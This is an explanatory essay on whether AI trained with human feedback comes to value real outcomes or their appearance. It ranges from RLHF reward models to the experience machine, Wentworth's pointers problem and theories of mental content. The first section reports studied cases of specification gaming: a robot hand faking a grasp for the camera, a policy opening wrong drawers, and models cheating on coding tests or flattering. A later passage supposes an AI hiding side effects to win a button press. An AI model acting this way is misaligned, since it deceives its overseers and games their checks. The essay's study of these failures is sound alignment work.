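# Whether learned values refer to the world or to humans' observations of it

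## What could an AI trained on human feedback learn to value?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it when they cannot write a goal down as a formula but can recognise good behaviour when they see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems trained with RLHF or its variants. The people judging a system rarely see everything it did. They see a video, a log or the system's own report. An AI that earns good judgements may therefore have learned to bring about the results people want, or to bring about whatever makes people believe they got those results. These two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to find out which one the training has produced.

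OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case from work with DeepMind. People watched short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better ones. The robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but instead it put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that on video it appeared to be holding it. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let viewers judge depth.

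This case illustrates five terms used later. The world state is how things actually are, including the parts nobody sees. Here it includes the positions of the hand and the ball in three dimensions. The observation is what a person or sensor receives from the world state, in this case a flat video in which a hand around the ball looks much like a hand in front of it. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the behaviour. In 2017 that was a person, and in newer work it is often another AI model. A reward model learns from the evaluator's judgements to score behaviour, and the policy is the part of the AI that chooses the movements and learns to score well. The policy has no direct access to what the evaluator wants. It learns about grasping only through a video, a person's impression of the video, and the reward model's prediction of that impression.

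### How the training works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method behind the robot hand. The policy started by acting more or less at random. The system cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to an evaluator in pairs. The evaluator marked one clip as better, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the system discarded the pair. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The written instructions told evaluators to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which was sensible but made the video their only evidence. The researchers also dropped the usual penalty for large torques from their robot benchmarks, because a person watching cannot see torque.

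The next step is to fit the reward model to these choices, and for that one needs an assumption about how choices relate to values. The standard one, in the notation of Lang and colleagues, is

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

Here s and s′ are two stretches of behaviour, each written as a sequence of world states, and P(s ≻ s′) is the probability that the evaluator prefers s. The return G is the total value of a sequence to the evaluator, calculated by adding up the rewards at each moment, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better sequence. When two sequences have equal returns, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. When the returns differ by 2, the evaluator picks the better sequence about 88% of the time if β is 1, and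 almost always if β is 3. Christiano and colleagues set β to 1 and added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between returns, so adding ten points to every return changes nothing. Solving it for the difference gives G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)). Unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who chooses according to this formula and sees the full world state therefore determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Skalse and others, and begin their own paper by dropping the assumption that the evaluator sees everything.

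In the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. In the 2017 work, the three steps ran at the same time, so evaluators kept receiving new clips from the improving policy. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and for nearly all of it the reward model's predictions took the place of human judgments.

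### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Suppose the hand scores highly after training. The system may track outcomes, meaning that its scores or choices of action vary with what really happened even when appearances stay the same. It may instead track appearances, so that its scores or choices vary with what the evaluator sees even when the facts stay the same. A toy version that scores success as 1 and failure as 0 shows where the two differ.

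| What happened | What the video seems to show | Score when tracking outcomes | Score when tracking appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the ball | A grasp | 1 | 1 |
| The hand is far from the ball | No grasp | 0 | 0 |
| The hand hovers between camera and ball | A grasp | 0 | 1 |
| The hand holds the ball at an angle that hides the grip | No grasp | 1 | 0 |

If every training clip comes from the first two rows, the two reward models score each clip identically, so the formula above gives the same probability for every choice under both models. Adding more clips of this kind cannot distinguish them. A more careful evaluator would not help either, because the evaluator is already right each time. If training produces one rule and not the other, the reason must lie outside the comparisons, for instance in which rule is easier for the network to learn.

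Clips from the third row do distinguish the two hypotheses, but when the evaluator is fooled, they favour the reward model that tracks appearances. Shown a hovering hand and a hand that plainly misses, the evaluator prefers the hovering one. A reward model that tracks appearances predicts this preference, while one that tracks outcomes gives both clips 0 and predicts that the evaluator is equally likely to choose either. This was roughly the situation with the robot hand. The white lines let the evaluator see that a hovering hand was not grasping the ball, which turned the third row into a case of the second. This fixed what OpenAI called "this particular problem", but it also meant that both hypotheses fit the training again. A policy that aimed to grasp the ball and one that aimed only to look as if it had would now both have reason to grasp it, at least until another angle made a miss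 look like a grasp.

Evaluators still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) tests Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that can score robot videos automatically. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended up holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as asked. It may have misread videos that showed whether the robot had succeeded, whereas the 2017 raters lacked the depth cues they needed. Either way, the policy learns from a score based on the evaluator's impression of what the robot did.

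### Values, scores and aims

One can ask whether the human's values, the reward model's scores, or the trained policy's aims refer to the world or to observations of it. People often switch between these three questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

The evaluators in 2017 rewarded a hovering hand because they wanted the ball grasped and believed that it had been. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) formalises this. It describes behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand". To get the true value of a behaviour, multiply how far each feature is really present by how much the person likes it, then add up the results. The feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how far the person believes each feature to be present. For the hovering hand, the true value is 0 and the feedback is 1, even though the person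 likes a grasped ball equally in both sums. Feedback that follows appearances can thus come from somebody who cares only about the facts. Lang and Forré propose using the evaluator's beliefs to interpret the feedback. Developers could then credit the praise to grasping, which the evaluator thought they were praising, but they would first need to know what the evaluator believed, which is difficult.

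Some reward model failures don't come from evaluators misperceiving what happened. In *Specification gaming*, a survey of AI systems that satisfy the literal goal without achieving the intended outcome, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the robot hand example to inaccurate human feedback and mention poor generalisation as another way a reward model can go wrong. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* gives an example of poor generalisation. When the researchers stopped collecting feedback early in training, the policy reached situations for which the reward model had no labels, and the reward model overestimated the reward. In the game Pong, the policy ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point, even though no evaluator had mistaken an endless rally for a win.

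A reward model can reproduce an evaluator's blind spots even when it has information the evaluator lacks. In the 2017 method, the reward model received the same input as the policy, which for a simulated robot can include exact positions and velocities. Its inputs could therefore include the hand's location, and it could still learn to score hovering as a success, because the labels came from somebody who had only the video.

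Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. In a harmless case, Christiano and colleagues asked raters comparing clips of Ant, a simulated walking robot, to prefer those in which it stood upright. The resulting policy did better on the real task than one trained on comparisons that a program made by applying the real reward. Nobody valued the upright posture for itself, so even someone who knew exactly what that reward model scored would still have to work out which part of it people cared about.

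How the policy responds to flawed scores is again a separate question. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that takes camera images as input. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points, and the 1.6-point change in wrong-drawer failures was within the noise. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

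Robometer looked like a good reward model by the usual measure. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. Most failures in the data were feeble attempts that got nowhere, and these were easy to score low. Training moves a policy towards behaviour that scores higher than what it would otherwise have done, so attempts on the correct drawer and the wrong drawer both became more common, replacing the feeble attempts. A developer who watched only the success rate would have been right that the policy was learning the task, but would have missed that it was also getting better at something that merely resembled the task.

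Even so, behaviour of this kind does not reveal a policy's aims. OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", which accurately describes the result. But the robot hand's policy may have had no representation of a camera or a person. A habit of moving the hand to a certain spot would have earned the same reward, as long as the camera stayed where it was. Correct rewards do not guarantee the intended aim either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The paper itself studies reward-seeking, in which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Such behaviour can look exactly like good intentions while the grader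 is watching.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to expect such gaps. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a policy shaped this way need not come to value the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, add that several quite different motives would do equally well under the same training. A policy might want the reward, it might have an unrelated long-term goal and do well in training to gain influence later, or it might run on a patchwork of narrow habits. They also point out that current models probably finish training without some of the cheats that their rewards would have favoured, because they never tried them. A flawed reward model therefore makes a flawed policy more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

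Some direct evidence suggests that a policy can diverge from the scores used to train it, in either direction. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, and instructed it to pass the tests even by cheating. It cheated 28% of the time. They kept only the solutions that did not cheat, removed the instruction, and trained the model on the rest. On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated more often than before, although every answer it had trained on was acceptable. This is most likely because about a third of the answers came with reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests. The training set had only 146 examples, and the same data reduced cheating in two stronger models that already cheated a great deal, though by less than ordinary training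 did.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) had models answer under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them as though the instructions had allowed it. The models became less prone to flattery and to writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests, even though the faulty training signal was unchanged.

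## Do people value the world itself, or only what they see of it?

The people who praised the hovering robot hand presumably wanted the robot to grasp the ball. The contrast between tracking outcomes and tracking appearances depends on that assumption. If people cared only about how things look to them, a convincing video would have given the evaluators everything they wanted, and a reward model that tracked appearances would have learned their values correctly. Philosophers have argued over a version of this question for fifty years, mostly through a thought experiment about an imaginary machine.

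### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether you would plug into a machine that neuropsychologists could use to give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would believe it was really happening. Every two years you would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside.

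Nozick thought people would realise that they would not plug into an experience machine, which would give them any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He suggested that people want to do certain things, and sometimes want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He thought this too would leave something out, because the machine would be living your life for you. So people resist the tank partly because they care about outcomes and partly because they want to bring those outcomes about themselves. An AI could frustrate the second wish even if every outcome were good.

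A case Nozick published in 1989 is closer to the evaluators' situation. It describes a man whose life is full of satisfactions, all of which depend on deceptions he will never detect. The critics who praise his work laugh at it in private, his partner is having affairs, and his children detest him. Nozick wrote that few of us would wish such a life on our own children. The man is happy because he believes his family loves him, but he wants them to actually love him. His pleasure depends on his beliefs, as an evaluator's praise does, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he wants only the beliefs.

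Nozick argued against the idea that only felt experience matters. The best-known form of this idea is hedonism about wellbeing, which holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of 28 scholars who took the thought experiment to refute all theories of this kind. But the thought experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly. Even if most people value contact with reality, it may not be good for them, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't make it wrong not to. At most, the value of reality is the best explanation of why people refuse the machine, and the argument would fail if there were a better one.

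### Why people refuse to plug in

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. Their written reasons often differed from the ones Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused the machine did not accept the terms of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. Some wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to ignore these.

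The most serious rival explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested it in 2010 by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your entire life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to leave it. Only 3 of 24 participants chose to leave when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, while half did when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco.

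The prison result proves little by itself, since a miserable life outside the machine gives anyone a reason to stay in it. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the participants preferred the life they knew even though the alternative was both real and wealthy. But leaving that life may also mean losing everyone in it. Weijers reports Smith's criticism that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's, which may exaggerate the status quo bias, though Weijers thinks a noticeable bias would remain after correcting for this. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the story makes the bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

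Weijers tried to cancel the bias instead. In his scenario, students advised a stranger called Boris, who had learned that he had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had happened in the machine. He had to choose one for the rest of his life, and would forget choosing. The students had to say which was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who had chosen it for themselves in Nozick's version.

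Two of Weijers's earlier surveys give some idea of how much the starting point contributes. When students advised a stranger without this half-and-half history, 45 of 93 (48%) recommended the machine. With the history added, 75 of 124 (60%) did. The 12-point difference is on the edge of statistical significance and much smaller than the gap between choosing for oneself and advising a stranger. Weijers expected that advising a stranger would also weaken status quo bias, so 12 points may understate the starting point's effect. But advising a stranger also makes it easier to forget about family and tolerate the idea of the tank, and the surveys do not separate these effects.

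In a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that offered pleasant experiences instead. This may be because people dislike the machinery more than they dislike losing touch with reality. The results would also fit people who object to illusion but not to pleasure, because the pill changed how they would feel without changing their perception of the world. Someone who took it could still know who their friends were.

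Rowland saw a problem in Boris's choice too, because Weijers had made the machine much more enjoyable than reality. A student could value both pleasure and reality and still recommend the machine for the extra pleasure. In Rowland's version, Boris would be equally happy either way, half of his best experiences had been in the machine and half in reality, and both options meant a new life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

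A hedonist should answer that it makes no difference, but Rowland's form had no box for that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent participants would also have split roughly evenly between the boxes. The reply is persuasive about which life people prefer, but the study cannot measure how strongly they prefer it, because even a slight preference for reality would settle a choice between two equally happy lives.

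Status quo bias therefore explains part, and perhaps much, of the large majority that Nozick's original story produces. It does not easily explain Rowland's result, where neither option kept things as they were. The surveys suggest that most people give contact with reality some weight, and that many would trade it for enough pleasure. But the surveys are small, their participants are mostly students, and the wording of the questions strongly affects the results. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases either. De Brigard has not changed his mind, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds the example of virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

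### What hedonism leaves open

Defenders of the view that only experience matters to wellbeing have suggested influences on people's answers besides survey bias. Silverstein argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of an experience machine. If so, a refusal to enter may reflect what usually brings pleasure rather than what is valuable in itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer considered two lives that feel identical, one real and one simulated. They said that the real life does some good for other people, and that we let this moral difference affect our judgement of which life is better for the person living it. Both explanations are hard to test by asking people for their reasons, because people may not notice these influences.

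Even if they are right that nothing affects your wellbeing except how your life feels, you could still care about more than your own observations. Wellbeing is what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and people care about other things too. A parent might think the machine would be best for her and still want her children to be safe, whether or not she ever learns that they are.

Hedonists who care about others are in the same position. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible for everyone wants other people to actually have it, but cannot observe their pleasure directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a person would normally have to refuse the machine, because they could produce more happiness by staying outside and helping others. The claim that matters for training AI is only that people want some things to be true that they may never see. This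 is weaker than the claim Nozick defended, and most hedonists can accept it.

### A person who cares about things she never observes

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what such caring consists of, and why it would be hard to pass on to an AI. He replaces the human with a much simpler figure, an ideal Bayesian agent, meaning one that assigns probabilities to everything it is unsure of and updates them correctly on evidence. The agent has a causal model of the world, a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. It picks the action a that maximises

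E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)]

X stands for all the variables in the model, O for those the agent has observed so far, and o for what it observed. The term do(A = a) means that the agent itself sets its action to a, so the calculation covers only what the action causes. The utility function u assigns a value to each way the world could be, and E is the average of that value, weighted by the agent's probabilities.

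Most of the variables in a person's model of the world are latent, which means that she infers them and never observes them directly. She infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes and the vibrations that reach her ears. People care about things like trees and moods, so the human utility function depends mostly on latent variables.

An agent following the formula can value the world itself, rather than its own opinion of how things are going. Suppose a donor wants a distant village to have clean water, and assigns a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. She will never go there and will see only an inspector's report. If she pays for repairs, the water will be clean with probability 0.8 and the inspector will report truthfully. If she bribes the inspector instead, she is certain to get a good report, but the water will be clean with probability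 0.1. Her expected utility is 0.8 for the repairs and 0.1 for the bribe, so she pays for the repairs. Someone who valued a good report instead would score the same options 0.8 and 1, and would pay the bribe.

The donor would refuse the bribe even if she could take a drug afterwards to forget it. After taking it, she would sincerely believe that the water was clean, but she judges her options by what she knows now, which is that the water probably won't be clean. Nozick's deceived life has the same structure. The formula includes an expectation because she has to choose without knowing the facts, but u is still a function of the facts.

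People can value something without ever finding out whether they got it. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If they left your name off, they would have cheated you, even if you never found out. In other cases, no amount of data would be enough to find out. Even a perfect reasoner cannot work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, and a smiling face may or may not belong to a happy person. *How path-dependent are human values?* (2022) uses the word "latent" for a narrower class of variables, those that have no causal effect on anything we observe. Wentworth's argument requires only that the observations are compatible with more than one value of the variable.

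The agent doesn't even need to compute its utility. Suppose u is a sum of many terms, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃. Then the agent can compare its options using only f₃(X₃), because the decision doesn't change the other terms. Wentworth borrows the idea of lazy evaluation from programming, where a short program can represent an infinite list because it computes each entry only when it is needed. Human world models seem to work similarly. You can value the happiness of a person in Mumbai whom you have never thought about or included in any calculation.

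This makes values hard to read off from behaviour. Wentworth points out that if nothing you do affects certain people, your choices cannot reveal how much you care about them. The discussion below his post contains a more general argument. Take any utility function u over latent variables and define a new one over observations and actions alone:

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, A]

An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u, so nobody could tell from its choices which function it was using. For the donor, u′ is 1 for a good report after repairs, 0 for a bad report after repairs, and 0.1 for a good report after a bribe. These values again give an expected utility of 0.8 for repairs and 0.1 for the bribe.

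The two functions imply different preferences when her beliefs change. Suppose she learns that another charity has already fixed the wells, so that the water is clean whatever the inspector reports. If she values clean water, the report stops mattering to her, but if u′ in its original form were her utility function, she would still prefer a good report after repairs to any other result. The functions therefore differ in how values respond to new information about the world, and records of past choices may contain very little about that.

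### What an AI would learn from asking

Asking people directly may not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows you pictures from several possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. The AI doesn't yet know that this matters to you, so it has no reason to point it out, and you rank the world as highly as one without the genocide. In another world, you see mass graves in a news broadcast and rank it low. From these answers, the AI could conclude that you prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

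This is the robot hand problem on a larger scale. An AI that optimises for the ranking will favour whatever makes a world seem better to the person ranking it, including that person's ignorance of bad things.

A natural remedy is to ask people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. Someone who hears that a plan involves bribing an inspector can object before seeing any reports. Wentworth thinks this would work for ideal reasoners who had accurate models and unlimited computing power, and who knew where each action fitted into their model. But real people rank actions by what their own models lead them to expect, so their rankings inherit all the faults of those models. They cannot work out all the consequences of a complicated plan, and their models may predict the consequences wrongly. Some actions may have no place in their models at all, as genetic engineering would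 have had none in the models of premodern people.

In the genocide case, there is at least a fact that the person has missed. Wentworth's example of ghosts is harder. Suppose you want ghosts to be happy and, as with living people, would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for you, because your utility function depends on a variable in your model that corresponds to nothing in the world.

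Ghosts are an extreme case of a problem that could affect most of what people value. People had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and they still express them in terms of people, homes and friendships rather than arrangements of those fields. An AI with a more accurate model might predict the world using quite different variables. Its predictions may be wrong if it plans with the human's model, but the things the human values may not be defined in its own. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because a latent variable seems, to the person who has it, to point at a real thing. The problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another model of it, such variables correspond to, if any, and to say what "correspond" means.

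He does not think the answer is always "nothing". The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and you can learn about one tree by examining another. An alien with a radically different way of thinking could discover the same pattern, because it is useful for prediction. Later work on "natural latents" tries to make this precise. If most of the things people care about are like trees, the dilemma is much less severe than the ghost example makes it seem.

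### Helping someone whose concepts you don't share

Abram Demski had been discussing related problems before Wentworth wrote his post. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separates several issues that people tend to confuse. One is that humans lack the processing power to evaluate all the options properly, which accounts for much of the genocide case. Another is that many different values fit the same behaviour. He thinks Wentworth's main subject was a third issue, which he calls ontology mismatch. Even if an AI extracted human values exactly, it would not automatically know how to pursue them, because they would refer to things that its own model does not contain.

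His example is depression. People talk about it as though it were a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Humans might want to get rid of depression but be unable to hold this more detailed picture in their heads, while an AI models all the separate problems and has no variable for depression. The AI should be able to help them more effectively than someone with the cruder concept could. But it could instead aim to convince people that depression has been cured, since it can represent their belief. Or it could fall back on the human model and lose its advantage.

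Wentworth suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should recognise this instead of using the best bad one. He prefers to start from the point of view of the person who wants help. She can believe that someone else is a better judge of depression than she is, such as a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for explaining it. By her own standards, then, a good AI is one whose estimates of depression vary with how depressed people really are. Agreement with her estimates would be the wrong target, because the AI could also achieve it by fooling her.

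This definition is a useful account of what people want from an AI, and it does not require the AI to think as they do. It is less helpful for checking whether they have got it. People would have to judge whether the AI tracks depression from what they can see of the AI, and a persuasive AI could mislead them about that too. Demski notes that they can also examine how the AI works and form a view on whether it is trying to fool them. This second source of evidence is also only partly visible to them.

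### After the ghosts

Several readers thought the ghosts posed no problem. If there are no ghosts, there are none to be unhappy. One can also want any ghosts that exist to be happy without believing in them, just as one can hope that nobody is trapped in a collapsed building. Demski accepts that the original example is too easy and makes it harder in stages. He first imagines a society where people explain nearly all their moral ideas, including honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives, by saying that these keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. Learning that there are no ghosts would then affect nearly all of their morality.

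Even this might not be a problem for an AI that could predict how people would change their minds on hearing the news, so he adds that the people don't trust their own reactions. They might drop the explanation but keep the values, and still think lying is wrong. They might discard everything they had justified by appeal to ghosts, which would leave them with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but little attachment to truth or family. Or they might go through their values one by one, keeping those they would have come to anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted. Predicting which reaction will occur does not settle which would be best, and these people would want help thinking it through before anyone acted on their first response.

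Commenters on Wentworth's post also suggested that people might keep the goal of making their ancestors happy in a more abstract sense, without believing that the ancestors are still around. Critics there doubted that many human values depend on such fragile beliefs. A person who says she protects her family for the ghosts will most likely keep protecting her family after she stops believing in ghosts, because most of her motivation never depended on them. That seems right for most people and most beliefs, but losing a belief has sometimes changed what people thought was worth doing, so an AI could not assume that the values would always survive intact.

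### Carrying a utility function into a new model

A formal treatment of this kind of change is older than Wentworth's post. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers a single agent that replaces its own model of the world with a better one. Its utility function refers to states of the old model, and the agent cannot plan until it has some way to apply that function to the new one. De Blanc's approach is to look for a correspondence between the two sets of states under which the same actions have the same consequences in both models, as nearly as possible. The agent can then value a new state s′ by averaging over the old states s that correspond to it:

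U_new(s′) = Σₛ P(s | s′) U_old(s)

Here P(s | s′) is the weight that the correspondence gives to the old state s when the new state is s′. If each new state corresponds to a single old state, it has the same utility as that old state.

This works well when the new model describes the same thing in more detail or slightly differently. If an agent thought that a corridor had four positions and discovers that it has five, it can match the old ends to the new ones and spread the middle positions between them. But the method matches states by how they behave. Suppose that in the old model the ancestors' ghosts are either content or discontented. Burning incense makes them content, and a year of neglect makes them discontented again. In the new model there are no ghosts, only an altar where somebody has or hasn't burned incense within the past year. The two models match perfectly, because burning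 incense moves each from one state to the other and neglect moves it back. The agent would therefore value recently burned incense as much as it used to value contented ghosts.

Some people might be happy with that and keep up the ritual for its own sake. Others would think they had been wasting incense. The correspondence is the same for both groups because it uses no information about why they cared. It turns something that was valuable only as a means of pleasing the ghosts into the goal. It also gives no warning, since the fit is perfect by its own standard. In this situation, Demski wanted the AI to notice that no good translation existed.

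In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy proposes a different construction. She thinks Wentworth's post restates a known problem more than it discovers a new one, and that it omits the important fact that people learn. People shift their confidence among a range of hypotheses, rather than holding one fixed model that turns out to be true or false. This removes some of the paradox of having values defined in a false model, but the values then have to make sense under every hypothesis a person might come to believe.

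Kosoy's solution starts with a deliberately loose basic model, which contains the things the person cares about but leaves open much of how those things behave. A reward function r assigns a value to each state of this model. Every detailed hypothesis about the world must come with an interpretation ι, which maps each of the hypothesis's states to a state of the basic model in a way that respects how the states change. The value of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). An agent built like this can pursue things that it never observes, without knowing in advance which hypothesis is true. However, the basic model can never change. If it allows for a world without ghosts, the agent can learn that it lives in one. Otherwise, the agent must interpret every possible world as containing ghosts in some condition.

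Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI to use the person's starting beliefs as well as her values, so that the person would see its decisions as sensible. Kosoy argues that such an AI could still do better than the person because it can observe more, act in more ways and run computations that the person cannot. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations but disagree about how good things are. For anyone who has only the video, the hovering hand and the real grasp are a small example of such a pair.

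### Does an AI that understands English have this problem?

Another criticism is that the problem assumes an AI with strange concepts, whereas language models learned theirs from human writing. A robot controlled by a language model can be asked to pass the butter and will pick up the butter on the table, without needing a mathematical theory of what "butter" refers to. This objection has grown stronger since 2020. Current models can discuss depression in everyday and clinical terms, and they can explain what somebody who lights incense for their ancestors is hoping for, so it has become hard to believe that a capable AI would have no concept of happiness or clean water.

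One reply is that two parties can use the same word for different things. An AI's concept of a fusion power plant might capture the most efficient way to produce fusion, while a person asking for one assumes it will be safe. Physicists have kept the word "gravity" through several theories that disagree about what it is. But people often misunderstand each other this way and mostly sort it out by talking, so the reply shows a risk of error without showing that the error would be large or permanent.

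A different criticism is that a person may have no single set of true values to understand. On this view, asking for a person's true values is like asking for the true fraction that equals pi. There are only better and worse approximations, such as 22/7 and 355/113, and which one to use depends on the purpose. According to a reply in the same discussion, human preferences may indeed leave many comparisons open, and describing a person might require several utility functions. But each function would still depend on things the person infers rather than observes, so the same difficulty would arise for each.

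The most important reply is that the problem remains even if the AI understands perfectly well what people want. Suppose training has made the AI maximise how often you press a button, and you promise to press it if the AI designs a fusion generator for you. The AI may know exactly what you mean by a generator and which side effects you would hate, but it would have no reason to avoid those you won't notice until after you have pressed the button. Critics of the original post suggested calling this a separate problem of motivation, since the AI already has the right concept and the question is how to make it care. Defenders answered that the developers still have to find that concept inside the AI, or give feedback that favours it over every similar one, and that feedback based on what people notice favours the goal of getting the button pressed.

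## What makes an internal state refer to an outcome rather than to its signs?

To find the concept of clean water inside an AI, developers would need to know what makes an internal state refer to clean water rather than to reports of it. Reports are usually accurate, so a state that correlates with one mostly correlates with the other. Philosophers of mind have argued about the same problem in animals since the 1980s, often by discussing what frogs and toads see.

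When a fly passes a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog darts out its tongue. The signal correlates with the fly, but it correlates equally well with the light coming from the fly and with the small dark pattern that this light makes on the frog's retina. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls the problem of explaining what makes the signal about the fly, rather than the light or the retinal pattern, the distality problem. The fly is a distal (distant) cause of the signal, and the retinal pattern is a proximal (nearby) one. A separate dispute, over whether the frog represents the fly as a fly, as food or as a small dark moving thing, assumes that the signal is about something outside the frog.

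What an internal state refers to determines when it is mistaken. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes every representation as dividing the possibilities into those that make it true and those that make it false. Suppose someone flicks a pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. The frog's signal is false if it is about flies, but true if it is about a pattern on the retina, because the pattern is there. Likewise, a reward model that gives the hovering robot hand a high score has made a mistake if its internal state is about grasping, but not if the state is about how the video looks.

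The simplest theory, that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, has two problems. It cannot single out the fly, because the light and the retinal pattern cause the signal just as reliably. It also makes mistakes impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and believes she is looking at a cat. If foxes can cause this belief, the theory implies that it means "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right.

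### Several signs of one thing

Fred Dretske's 1986 answer starts with some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets point them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can instead lead them up to their death. When this happens, a bacterium's magnet has gone wrong if its job is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but it has worked perfectly if its job is to indicate local magnetic north. Dretske thought nothing about the bacterium settles which job the magnet has, because the bacterium has only one way of detecting low oxygen.

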